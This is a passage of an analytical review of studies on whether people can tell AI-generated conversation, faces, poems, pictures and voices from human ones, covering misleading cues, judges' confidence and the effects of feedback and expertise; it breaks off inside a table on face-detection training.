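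These findings fit together if judges mainly compare a witness's warmth with that of the polite, helpful AI they expect. A friendly stranger in a chat window can then seem like an AI, and a sulky one like a person. In customer service, where everyone expects politeness, a little extra warmth does not suggest a machine. This is a guess, and comparing the sarcastic prompt with the minimal one does not test it properly. Sarcasm adds humour and personality as well as removing warmth, and judges also called witnesses machines for lacking personality. Some judges also treat a lack of warmth as a sign of a machine. The student who mistook a classmate for one complained that there was "no deeper connection".

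The evidence so far is stronger for informality than for warmth. The informal GPT-4o beat the sarcastic one by 20 points and was the only version to pass as human more often than people did. In the Finnish test, colloquial language repeatedly led judges to choose the wrong witness. No experiment discussed here has varied a character's warmth while keeping its spelling and vocabulary the same, so the size of any separate effect is unknown.

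Whether readers like a message may also affect who they think wrote it. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, participants preferred the machines' answers on the hardest moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to save five. They also agreed more with answers they believed a person had written, regardless of who wrote them. Either they assumed that people had written the answers they found acceptable, or they were kinder to an answer once they decided a person wrote it. The experiment does not establish which came first.

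## Whether faces, poems and voices show the same error

Typing habits can't mislead someone looking at a photograph of a face. If people also judge artificial faces, poems or voices to be human more often than they do real human ones, the error isn't limited to one persona prompt and more likely comes from what people expect of anything human.

### Artificial faces

Faces provide the clearest case. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues reanalysed data that Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid had published a year earlier. Their 315 participants had labelled faces as real or artificial, some from photographs of real people and others made by Nvidia's image generator StyleGAN2. Miller and colleagues separated the results by the race of the face, then showed the White faces to 124 new judges.

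| Faces and judges | Artificial faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
|---|---|---|
| White faces, 315 earlier judges | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Other faces, the same judges | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| White faces, 124 new judges | 65.9% | 51.1% |

Only the White artificial faces were judged human unusually often, and this was true for both groups of judges. A habit of answering "human" can't explain this, because the same people called real White faces human only about half the time. The new judges' d′ averaged −0.49, a value at which someone choosing between one artificial and one real face would pick the real one about 36% of the time.

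Each new judge saw 50 artificial and 50 real faces, one at a time and without a time limit. The real photographs matched the artificial ones in sex, posture and expression. Nightingale and Farid had also removed artificial faces with obvious faults, which made the set more convincing, although anyone setting up a fake profile would do the same. Since they screened the faces of every race, the screening can't explain why only the White ones misled people.

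The three faces that judges most often called human were all artificial, and at least 90% of the people who saw each one called it human. Four of the five faces most often called artificial belonged to real people.

### Why the artificial faces looked real

To find out which cues were responsible, Miller and colleagues recruited another 610 people, who each rated the faces on one of 14 attributes, such as how familiar or how well proportioned they seemed. The researchers did not tell these raters that some faces were artificial and excluded those who guessed, so ideas about AI should not have affected the ratings. They then used the lens model to compare the attributes that distinguished AI faces from human ones with those that had influenced the earlier judges.

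| Attribute | Faces that had more of it | Faces judges associated it with |
|---|---|---|
| Good proportions | Artificial | Real |
| Familiarity | Artificial | Real |
| Memorability | Real | Artificial |
| Attractiveness | Artificial | Artificial |
| Symmetry | Artificial | Artificial |
| Consistent lighting | Artificial | Artificial |
| Distinctiveness | Real | Neither |

Judges interpreted the first three attributes in the wrong direction and the next three correctly. They also ignored distinctiveness, image quality and expressiveness, all of which would have helped them. The misreadings had a larger combined effect than the correct readings (−0.67 against +0.37 on a standardised scale), with proportion contributing most to the error, so the verdicts were reversed.

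Miller and colleagues explain the differences with face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. It treats every face as a point in a many-dimensional space, with the average face at the centre, most faces near it and distinctive ones further out. A generator that learns from thousands of photographs reproduces their most common features best, so its faces should fall closer to the centre than a sample of real people would. Faces near the centre tend to look familiar and attractive and are easily forgotten. The raters did find the artificial faces more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable.

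The theory might also explain the difference between races, since about 69% of the photographs Nvidia used to train StyleGAN2 showed White people. But the second experiment used only White faces, so it didn't test whether the artificial faces of other races were further from the average, and this part of the explanation is still an inference.

The artificial faces were more typical than real ones, and the judges misinterpreted that difference because of their beliefs. Someone who knew that StyleGAN2 favours the average could have used the same attributes to find the artificial faces. A computer program given only the average ratings of the 14 attributes did so with 94% accuracy. A single viewer could not expect to do as well, because averaging the ratings of about twenty people removes much of the noise, but the result shows that ordinary people could see the differences.

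The explanation is also incomplete, because over half of the effect (−0.22 of a total of −0.41) remained after Miller and colleagues allowed for all 14 attributes. They nevertheless say that the attributes account for most of it. Judges may have used other cues, or the ratings may have measured these attributes imperfectly.

Typicality fits the results for faces much better than those for conversation. Jones and Bergen also think that judges compare a witness with their idea of a person, but GPT-4.5's slangy persona was hardly an average participant. In both cases, people took a real difference as a sign of the wrong source.

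StyleGAN2 dates from around 2020 and generates new pictures of the kind it was trained on, whereas many later systems make images from written descriptions. If those newer systems reproduce the full variety of real faces, and not mainly the typical ones, this account predicts that judges will be fooled about half the time and no longer more often.

### Poems that are easier to like

The error is smaller with poems, and preference seems to matter more. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh tested whether 1,634 people could tell ChatGPT's poems from those of human poets. *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, a Springer Nature press release, reports that readers did slightly worse than chance.

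In a second experiment, Porter and Machery asked 230 readers to rate each poem on 14 qualities before saying who had written it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed these data in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). Five of the ten poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of different poets. Readers called ChatGPT's poems human 61% of the time and the poets' poems 55% of the time, which gives a d′ of about −0.15. With only ten poems, a different selection could easily have changed this small gap.

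Porter and Machery suggest that readers mistook the complexity of human verse for machine incoherence, and that they treated liking a poem as evidence that a person wrote it. Readers did prefer the machine's poems. When they rated how good each poem was on a seven-point scale, ChatGPT's averaged 5.30 and the poets' 4.18.

A preference that large is enough to produce the error. Chen and colleagues found that each extra point on the scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of a "human" verdict, whether or not a person had written the poem. ChatGPT's lead of 1.12 points on the scale should therefore have put its poems about 13 percentage points ahead in "human" verdicts, but they were only 6 ahead. If readers had liked both kinds equally, the poets might have led by about 7 percentage points, so something other than liking seems to have pushed readers slightly towards the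 right answer. This calculation assumes that liking and verdicts are related in the same way across poems as across readers of one poem, which the data can't establish.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disagrees with the readers' taste in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He may well be right about the poems, but the readers' verdicts depended on what they themselves thought of them. A reader who shared his view, and expected machines to write badly, would probably have been more accurate.

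ChatGPT 3.5 is also several generations old, and a newer model may be able to write dense, difficult verse. If Porter and Machery are right about how readers interpret difficulty, such verse could seem less human to most readers.

### Favourite pictures

Most of the evidence in *Beauty Is Human* comes from pictures. In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander invited readers of Astral Codex Ten to judge 50 pictures, 24 of them well-regarded human works and 26 made by image generators. More than 11,000 people took part. They called the AI pictures human 42% of the time and the human ones 63% of the time, which gives a d′ of about +0.53. On the whole, they could tell the two apart, but only weakly.

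Respondents also named a favourite picture, and 9,152 of them had judged whether a person made it. Of these, 76.6% believed a person had, compared with 54.6% of the other respondents who judged the same pictures. After allowing for how often each respondent answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, Chen and colleagues estimated the difference at 22.1 percentage points. The difference was almost the same for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, and it appeared for all 50 pictures. It was just as large among respondents who had never seen any of the pictures before, so recognising a famous painting can't be the reason.

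Even among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed that a person had made it.

The direction of influence is harder to establish. People may infer a human maker because they enjoy a work, or enjoy it more because they already think a person made it. In Alexander's test, people chose a favourite after giving all their verdicts, so the second explanation is possible. The poetry readers rated the poems before judging who wrote them, but they could have formed a suspicion about the author while reading. In the same experiment, people who were told that the poems were by named poets rated them 0.81 points higher than people who were told that an AI wrote them. Readers who weren't told the source rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI-written. Belief about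 the author can therefore change ratings by nearly enough to explain the second gap.

Some respondents' explanations support the idea that people judge a work to be human-made because they enjoy it. When respondents mentioned beauty, emotion or something similar in explaining their verdict on a picture, they judged it human 80% of the time. But fewer than 2% of the explanations for pictures mentioned such things, and Chen and colleagues identified them only by searching for keywords.

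Whichever way the causation runs, the link between liking a work and judging it human makes judges systematically wrong only when they prefer the machine's work. They clearly did in the poetry experiment. Among the pictures, AI works made up 55.6% of favourites, barely more than their share of the set, so liking could do little to reverse the verdicts overall. The picture test was also hard, because Alexander had excluded AI works with obvious defects. The judges were his readers, who may know more about AI than most people.

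### Voices in scam calls

The evidence on voices is much weaker. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 American listeners heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, each the opening of a scam call. Two male speakers recorded eight of the clips, and Play.ht, a commercial text-to-speech service, produced the other eight from the same four scripts. The scripts included bank and tax scams and false prize notifications, and the speakers delivered each in a calm and an urgent version. After each clip, listeners could answer "human", "AI" or "uncertain".

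The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight artificial clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. If the most common answer had been equally likely to be right or wrong on each clip, it would have been wrong on 11 or more of the 16 about one time in ten. Bhatti and colleagues count three human clips as correctly identified, but one of them was a tie.

They also report that listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, reliably below chance, but that figure counts every "uncertain" answer as a mistake. The published totals for each clip imply that accuracy was between 42% and 47% without those answers. Bhatti and colleagues also found a d′ of about zero, so these listeners were closer to being unable to tell AI voices from human ones than to being misled.

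The listeners' reasons are more informative than their score. They took filler words, pauses, stutters and breathing as signs of a person, apparently believing that machines do not stumble. One explained a verdict by saying the speaker "faltered in the speech at least once". But Bhatti and colleagues had written the same "uh"s and repetitions into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so listeners could not use them to tell the two apart. As with typos, accuracy could fall below 50% only if listeners relied on a cue that made the machine seem more human, such as expressiveness. Listeners associated lively delivery with people and flat delivery with AI, and several of the human recordings were monotone. The human speakers were reading scam scripts aloud for a study, which may have made them sound less natural than someone making a real call.

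### When the same beliefs are right

In another experiment, listeners who used similar cues were usually correct. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. Twenty-eight volunteers held short conversations with them in English or Chinese. Other people then listened to recordings in an online game and judged whether the second speaker was a person or a machine, earning points for accuracy and a place on a public leaderboard.

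By mid-September 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgements, of which 72.8% were correct. The systems passed as human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, while real people were judged human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. In the test recordings, players correctly identified the speech-to-speech systems 84% of the time and people 70% of the time, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about +1.5. Players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those least familiar with it.

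Li and colleagues also had people rate the recordings on 18 features of human speech. The systems came close to people on logic and on remembering what the other speaker had said. They did much worse on rhythm, emotion, hesitations, fillers and breathing, and they were too formal and too eager to agree. The machines rarely stumbled, so the belief that machines don't stumble was correct for these recordings.

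The two voice studies therefore differ largely in their machines, not in what listeners believed. The scam researchers could write hesitations into a script, just as a persona prompt can ask a language model for typos. Li and colleagues asked some of their systems to express themselves more like humans, but that did not produce convincing hesitations. A speech system that could hesitate on request might benefit from listeners' beliefs, as GPT-4.5 appears to have benefited from judges' beliefs about typing. The nine systems included voice versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The developers of all three have since released newer models, so the 72.8% may overstate how well people would do today.

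Judges can also do well with pictures when they can compare them. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, showed 46 Polish students of cognitive or computer science five pairs of artworks, each with one work by a person and one by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator from 2022. The students identified the artificial picture 75.2% of the time. They saw three other pictures one at a time and were right about those 46.4% of the time, which is compatible with guessing.

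Gajewska suggests that comparing two pictures helps because judges can look for the "less ideal" one. Students justified their choices by comparing the pair, although for two of the pairs they complained that shapes in the artificial picture were "too ideal". But the two formats used different pictures, and one pair, Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* and an artificial variation on it, may have been unfairly easy. 93.5% of the students got that pair right, many of them probably because they knew the painting. Without it, the average falls to about 71%.

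The results for single pictures also show how much the choice of items matters. Of the students, 78% thought a person had made DALL-E 2's picture of a melancholy golden retriever puppy drinking coffee in a diner, in the style of Edward Hopper. If that had been the only picture, the students would have looked badly misled. They had described odd combinations of subjects as a sign of AI in some of the pairs, but most did not apply that rule to the puppy. The face study is much less exposed to this problem because it used 200 faces and found the same reversal for men and women. OpenAI has replaced DALL-E 2 with better image generators, and a new test would be needed to show whether their pictures still look "too ideal" beside a painting.

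## Whether judges know when they are wrong

The finding that 78% of students thought a person made DALL-E 2's picture of a puppy doesn't show whether they were sure or guessing. Researchers can ask judges how confident they are, which helps answer two separate questions. One is whether judges are surer of their correct verdicts than of their wrong ones. The other is whether people who rate themselves as good judges are better than people who don't. The answers can differ, because someone may sense which of their verdicts are likely to be wrong and still overrate their skill.

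Judges' confidence can help show whether they are blind to the difference between machines and people or misled by a cue. An honest blind judge should report guessing, but people often feel sure of guesses, so high confidence alone doesn't show that a cue has misled them. The relation between confidence and accuracy matters more. A blind judge's confidence may vary for many reasons, but it can't be reliably higher on right verdicts or on wrong ones. A misled judge will feel surer, and will more likely be wrong, when a witness shows the misleading cue more strongly. Random clicking would not produce that pattern.

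### Confidence in conversations

In the three-party test, judges gave their confidence on a slider that ran from complete confidence in one witness, through "total guess" in the middle, to complete confidence in the other. Jones and Bergen plot the ratings for each machine, separately for right and wrong verdicts, but their main text reports no test of whether judges were more confident when they were right. That test would be most useful for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, since most verdicts on it were wrong. The data are public, so another researcher could run the test.

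At the end of the experiment, judges estimated how accurate they had been. Their estimates correlated with their actual accuracy among undergraduates but not among Prolific workers. A weak correlation of the same strength in both groups could easily reach significance in one and not the other, so this difference doesn't show that students are better at judging their own accuracy. The undergraduate result is also one of several exploratory comparisons with survey answers. None of those answers, including how well judges understood language models and how often they used chatbots, predicted accuracy in both groups.

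The measure of real accuracy was crude too. Each judge gave only four verdicts, against different machines, so a judge's score depended partly on which machines came up. This noise can hide a real correlation, so the absence of one among Prolific workers is weak evidence that they couldn't tell when they were wrong.

Rathi and colleagues measured individual accuracy better, because each of their 50 readers judged 50 transcripts. The readers' estimates of their own accuracy did not predict their actual accuracy. With 50 people, a correlation would need to be close to 0.3 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one. The readers were right 60% of the time overall, so they had some skill at the task but couldn't say how much.

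Two of the students who held the original conversations reported 100% confidence in verdicts that were wrong. One trusted "hbu" as a human sign, and the other suspected a classmate over the chips and guacamole. Rathi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

In the Finnish test, judges rated their confidence from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("completely certain"). Segersven and Henttonen examined whether confidence in the final verdict depended on the kinds of evidence judges had used. Judges who had looked for signs of a personal self at least once were less confident (β = −0.49, a standardised effect size), as were those who had asked about access to the physical world (β = −0.40). Judges who had relied on language showed no significant drop. Looking for a personal self had helped judges slightly and relying on language had hurt them,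 so lower confidence was associated with the better of these two methods.

Only six of the 36 judges never used language, so the analysis was unlikely to detect any effect of language on confidence. Doubt may also have led judges to ask about memories and feelings, rather than the reverse, because an unsure judge may keep asking and try more approaches.

The confidence ratings for single rounds are easier to interpret. Judges were right in only 2 of the 23 rounds in which they cited colloquial language. They gave the lowest confidence rating in 6 of those rounds (26%), about as often as in the other rounds (36 of 155, or 23%). The numbers are small, but there is no sign that judges noticed how unreliable this cue was.

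### Czech readers who erred when they felt sure

Milička and colleagues asked Czech readers to compare pairs of texts and rate their confidence from 1 to 7 after each pair. Readers who received no feedback were right 55.4% of the time overall, but their odds of being right fell by about 13% with each extra point of confidence (p = 0.005). When they gave the top rating, they were right less than half the time. They also answered faster when they were confident, so their confidence did not come from thinking longer.

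The 0.87 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences, such as which text the reader found easier to read, so it describes how confidence relates to accuracy when those influences are equal. The accuracy at the top rating does not depend on this adjustment and supports the same conclusion.

These readers' problem was which verdicts they were sure of, not how confident they were overall. The researchers told a second group after each verdict whether it was right. That group was about equally confident on average (4.2 against 4.3) but showed no negative link between confidence and accuracy. Its accuracy rose slightly with confidence, though not significantly (p = 0.086).

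### Faces and the Dunning-Kruger claim

Miller and colleagues asked judges in their face experiment to rate their confidence in each verdict from 0 to 100. They expected judges who made more errors to be less confident, since errors usually go with low confidence when people recognise faces or identify a suspect as eyewitnesses. This held weakly for real faces (r = −0.24), but for artificial faces, judges who made more errors were more confident (r = +0.39).

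They describe this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who argued in 1999 that people who are bad at a task overestimate themselves because noticing their mistakes requires the same skill they lack.

Critics of that research object that its best-known pattern can come from statistics alone. The usual analysis groups people by test score and compares each group's actual rank with its members' guesses. Suppose nobody knows their rank and everyone's guess varies randomly around the 50th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 13th percentile, will overestimate itself by about 37 points, and the top quarter will underestimate itself by as much. If most people also think they are slightly above average, the overestimate at the bottom grows and the underestimate at the top shrinks. The lowest scorers then look deluded, although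 they know no less about their own rank than anyone else.

This objection doesn't apply to the face study, because Miller and colleagues correlated errors with confidence ratings and never compared estimated scores with actual ones. If the ratings had been noise, the correlation would have been close to zero, and with 124 judges it would rarely have gone beyond 0.18 in either direction.

A stronger objection is that confident people may simply answer "human" more often. That answer is wrong for artificial faces and right for real ones, so people who give it more often will make more errors on artificial faces and fewer on real ones. Both correlations would then follow even if confident and unconfident people were equally good at telling the faces apart.

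Over all 100 faces, the two relations partly cancel. The correlation between confidence and total errors is very roughly 0.1 to 0.2, estimated from how widely the published significance tests suggest judges' error rates varied. A correlation that weak could be due to chance. So the claim in the paper's abstract that the people who made the most errors were the most confident holds for artificial faces but is doubtful for the task as a whole.

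The study also includes a measure that avoids this problem, called meta-d′. The related measure d′ describes how well a judge's verdicts separate artificial faces from real ones. Meta-d′ describes how well the judge's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones. It is positive if judges are more confident when right and negative if they are more confident when wrong. A general tendency to give high confidence ratings doesn't change it.

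| | Surer when right (meta-d′ above zero) | Surer when wrong (meta-d′ below zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Told the faces apart correctly (d′ above zero) | about 18% of judges | about 8% |
| Told them apart with the labels swapped (d′ below zero) | about 23% | 51% |

Meta-d′ was negative for 59% of the 124 judges. If confidence had been unrelated to accuracy, about half would have had a negative value by chance, and a share of 59% or more would have occurred only a few times in a hundred. The count by itself is therefore modest evidence that judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

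The link between the two measures is firmer. Judges with a lower d′ also had a lower meta-d′ (r = 0.48). Miller and colleagues take this to mean that the poorest performers were the least aware of their errors, but signal detection theory suggests another reading. Suppose judges base both their verdict and their confidence on the same impression of a face. Those who interpret it correctly will be surest when they are right, but those who interpret it backwards will be surest when they are wrong, and both of their measures will be negative. On the Dunning-Kruger account, poor judges lack the information to notice their errors, which would put their meta-d′ near zero. Negative values suggest that they had information and misread it, so "misled" describes them better than "unskilled and unaware".

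### Why confidence follows the crowd

The psychologist Asher Koriat has proposed a mechanism that would produce these reversals. He found that when people choose between two answers, they are more confident in the one most people would give, whether or not it is correct. He calls this the consensuality principle. On his account, people draw a few considerations from a stock that most people share, pick the answer that most of those considerations support, and are more confident the more the considerations agree. On most everyday questions the shared considerations support the right answer, so confidence is a good guide to accuracy. But if most people in a group believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, those who answer "Sydney" will tend to be more confident than those who answer "Canberra".

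For people judging whether a text came from a human or a machine, the shared stock would include beliefs about how machines write. The Czech readers seem to have believed that human text is easier to read. Without feedback, their odds of being right were nearly eight times higher when they had found the human text easier to read, so they must mostly have taken the more readable text for the human one.

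Judges can then be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 judges each see two pairs of witnesses, each a person and a machine, and each judge's confidence in an answer equals the share of judges who gave it. In the ordinary pair, the cues make the person seem slightly more human. In the misleading pair, only the machine uses slang.

| Pair | Picked the person (right) | Their confidence | Picked the machine (wrong) | Their confidence |
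|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 judges | 60% | 40 judges | 40% |
| Misleading | 20 judges | 20% | 80 judges | 80% |

Judges who are right are more confident than those who are wrong in the ordinary pair, but much less confident in the misleading pair. Over both pairs, average confidence is 50% for the 80 right verdicts and about 67% for the 120 wrong ones. The same judges, forming their confidence in the same way, seem to have insight into their own accuracy on one pair and none on the other.

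The example follows a general rule. Let *p* be the share of judges who are right about a given pair. Then

average confidence when right = Σ*p*² / Σ*p*

average confidence when wrong = Σ(1 − *p*)² / Σ(1 − *p*)

where Σ means adding up over all the pairs. Unless every pair has judges who all agree, the second average is larger exactly when overall accuracy is below 50%. Real confidence won't match consensus this neatly, but the rule gives a rough prediction: where judges do worse than guessing, they should also be surer of their wrong verdicts.

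The face results fit this fairly well. At least 79% of judges agreed on each of the five faces most often called human and the five most often called artificial, and the majority was wrong about eight of the ten. If confidence follows consensus, judges would have been very sure about many of the faces that most of them got wrong.

The Czech result is harder to explain this way. Those readers were right slightly more than half the time, so by the rule above they should have been more confident when they were right. Part of the reason they weren't may be that a few readers without feedback were repeatedly wrong, apparently because they kept to a mistaken strategy. Someone who trusts their own strategy can be confident and wrong even when most others would choose differently.

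There is fairly good evidence that people who read transcripts can't rate their own skill at this task, but the evidence for judges in live tests is mixed. Evidence of a reversal, in which people are surest when they are wrong, is stronger for the Czech texts than for the faces, and in both experiments people judged finished items that they couldn't question. The Finnish judges' ratings show misplaced trust in one cue, but not a reversal. The three-party test would be a good place to look for a reversal in conversation, because the same judges were mostly wrong about GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt and mostly right about ELIZA. If confidence follows consensus, they should have been surer of their wrong verdicts than their right ones on GPT-4.5, and the opposite on ELIZA.

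## Whether misled judges can learn to tell the difference

Nobody told the judges of GPT-4.5 the right answer after each game, so a judge who trusted a misleading cue had no reason to stop. Testing whether instruction, feedback or experience improves people's judgments can therefore help show whether the machines are indistinguishable from humans or the judges were misled. If people improve on the same material, it must contain a usable difference that they had misread or overlooked. If nothing helps, the claim that people cannot tell machines from humans becomes stronger.

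A judge who stops following a misleading rule and guesses instead will improve from 27% to 50% accuracy without being able to tell AI from people. To get above 50%, the judge also has to find a cue and interpret it correctly.

### The same games with other judges

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of 557 games from Jones and Bergen's five-minute test to other judges, most of them language models. Each judge saw both conversations from a game and had to say which witness was the person. The judges could not ask questions and were given no solved examples.

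| Judge | Games without a persona (286) | Games with the persona prompt (271) | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who played | 69% | 40% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% | 78% |

The middle column combines the games with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. In those games, both language-model judges did slightly but reliably better than guessing, while the human judges did reliably worse. But the persona prompt lowered the models' accuracy by about 36 points and the people's by about 29, so the models were not more resistant to it. They stayed above 50% because they were almost perfect without it.

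GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting machine text, was right in 89% of games when it read only the witnesses' messages, and the persona prompt made little difference to its accuracy. It identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 always identified it. Against the language models alone, GPTZero was right in roughly nine games out of ten, so the persona's messages nearly always differed detectably from the participants' messages. But people may be unable to see the statistical patterns in wording that GPTZero relies on, however long they practise.

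Hager and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on some of the games with the answers supplied. It was right 78% of the time on games it had not seen. A simpler program that used only word frequencies scored 47%, no better than guessing. Slang may be a sign of the machine in games with the persona and of the person in games without it, in which case no fixed list of words would work for both.

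An older model, GPT-3.5, was right in only 40% of the 557 games, too few to be bad luck. Every judge read the same transcripts, so the gap between 40% and 78% must come from differences between the models. Part of the newer models' advantage may be familiarity, since Hager and colleagues note that these models came out after the witnesses they judged and may have seen those witnesses' writing in training.

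Rathi and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o was a poor judge of two-party transcripts. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 60% for human readers of the same conversations, and Rathi and colleagues conclude that it is less sensitive to the difference between people and machines. Their own figures suggest otherwise. GPT-4o labelled 81% of all witnesses human, so it recognised 92% of the people but only 25% of the machines, which gives

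d′ = z(25%) − z(8%) ≈ +0.73

The human readers recognised 73% of the people and 53% of the machines, for a d′ of about +0.69. GPT-4o distinguished people from machines about as well as the human readers did, but lost accuracy because it chose "human" too often. Feedback on its overall score might have improved its accuracy a good deal without teaching it anything new about how machines write.

### Practice without answers

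People do not seem to improve much by judging more conversations when nobody corrects them. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of their three-party study, reports that Prolific workers became more accurate as they completed more games (p = 0.03), but undergraduates did not. No one judged more than four games. Jones and Bergen compared accuracy with nine characteristics of the judges in each population, so about one of the 18 results would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance.

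It is also unclear when the judges learned the results. Jones and Bergen state that participants learned the outcomes only at the end of the experiment. But participants were told in their instructions, which Hager and colleagues reprint as part of the persona prompt, that they would learn the witnesses' identities after each game. If the software did reveal them then, the Prolific workers' improvement may have come from this feedback.

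Every judge was due to meet the same persona twice, once played by GPT-4.5 and once by LLaMa. Jones and Bergen worried that judges would recognise it the second time, and planned to discard the second games if they did. Judges were not significantly more accurate on the second meeting in either population (p = 0.11 for undergraduates and 0.91 for Prolific workers).

Longer practice did not help either. The students who each read 50 transcripts for Rathi and colleagues did no better towards the end, though they received no feedback until they had finished.

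Judges in the three-party test who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others, even though the knowledge scale went up to people who research these models. Rathi and colleagues found the same among their readers. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) summarises a study by Chein and colleagues in which fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted who could detect machine text, but experience with smartphones and social media did not.

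These results could mean that the machines are indistinguishable from people, but we would also expect them if the judges were misled. A judge who thinks slang is a sign of a person, and is never told otherwise, will count each machine that uses slang as another person correctly identified.

### Feedback after every verdict

Milička and colleagues tested whether feedback helps judges tell the difference. They randomly assigned 254 Czech readers to a group that received feedback or one that did not, and showed each reader 17 pairs of texts, each text about 100 words long. To make each pair, they gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a real Czech text, told it to continue in the same style, and paired an excerpt from its continuation with one from the real continuation. After each verdict, readers in the feedback group saw both texts again with the correct labels, but were not told what to look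 for.

The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%, which correspond to d′ values of about 0.55 and 0.19. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct verdict grew by about 5% with each pair and more than doubled over the session, while the other group showed no improvement. Since the average includes the early pairs, readers who got feedback were probably right more than 65% of the time by the end.

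Readers were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, and both groups read texts from the same collection, so the difference between their scores must come from learning to use something in the texts. Readers in both groups tended to take the more readable text for the human one, though they found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. When the human text was the easier one, the odds of being right were nearly eight times as high for readers without feedback, but only 3.4 times as high for readers with it. Part of what readers learned from feedback, then, was to rely less on readability, though they still made the mistake.

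Feedback also weakened some beliefs about style. Readers without feedback were most accurate when GPT-4o's text was more formal, noun-heavy and tightly connected than the original, because they expected a machine to write that way. None of these features significantly predicted accuracy in the feedback group. No one in that group was wrong again and again, as a few of the other readers were, presumably because readers with feedback soon dropped strategies that kept failing.

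The experiment has two limits as evidence about misled judges. First, its untrained readers were already slightly better than chance, so it shows that feedback can correct some mistaken beliefs, but not that it can reverse an overall error. Second, GPT-4o wrote every AI text at a setting that always picks the most likely next word, which tends to produce repetition. In one passage, a mushroom expert begins one sentence after another with "I love". Readers may have learned to spot this kind of writing, which would have been less common at a different setting.

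Instructions may be less useful than examples. Milička and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Clark and colleagues tested three ways of training people: telling them which cues to trust, showing them examples with explanations, and showing them a labelled pair to compare. All three raised accuracy, but only the examples with explanations did so significantly.

### People who work with machine text

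The highest human scores come from people who had no training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), paid freelancers judged 300 English articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines.

GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first batch. Four freelancers who never used language models for writing labelled 57% of the machine articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. A fifth, who edited machine text every day, was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all of them did well. The five experts labelled 93% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones as AI, for a d′ of about 3.2. Over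 all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

The two groups interpreted some features of the same articles in opposite ways. The non-experts took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts also thought people wrote more grammatically than machines, but the experts knew that people made more mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues found that their judges of online profiles misread unusual words and errors in the same ways.

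Five people are too few to say how common this skill is. Russell and colleagues recruited the experts for their experience rather than giving experience to people chosen at random, so professional writers may have been good at this before they ever used a chatbot. But the experts' explanations refer to specific habits of specific models, which they could only have learned by reading a lot of machine text.

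It is less clear why frequent use helps here but not in the Turing tests. One possible reason is that the surveys in those tests asked how often people used chatbots but not what they used them for. People who edit machine text know that a machine wrote it, so each job gives them a labelled example, while people who ask a chatbot for recipes have little reason to study its prose. The articles were also much longer than the messages in a five-minute chat, and the models wrote them in something like their normal style, which the persona prompt in the Turing tests suppresses. A judge who knows how ChatGPT usually writes may be quicker to accept a witness who writes nothing like it.

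One of the experts, Annotator 3, made this mistake. They caught between 87% and 100% of the machine articles in the first three batches, but 17% in the fourth, when Russell and colleagues switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that used more contractions and slang. Two-thirds of Annotator 3's explanations for that batch mentioned formality, while none of their explanations for the previous two batches had.

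### Five minutes of training with faces

Studies of AI-generated faces can test whether judges who are clearly misled improve with training. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used 80 photographs of real people and 80 faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to the generator that made the faces Miller and colleagues studied. In one experiment, participants judged a single face at a time. In another, they saw a real and an artificial face together and picked the artificial one. Some participants were super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces.

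The training took about five minutes. Participants saw artificial faces with notes pointing out visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the examples again. The table gives the average d′ of each group.

| Participants | Task | No training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | One face | −0.49 | −0.07 |
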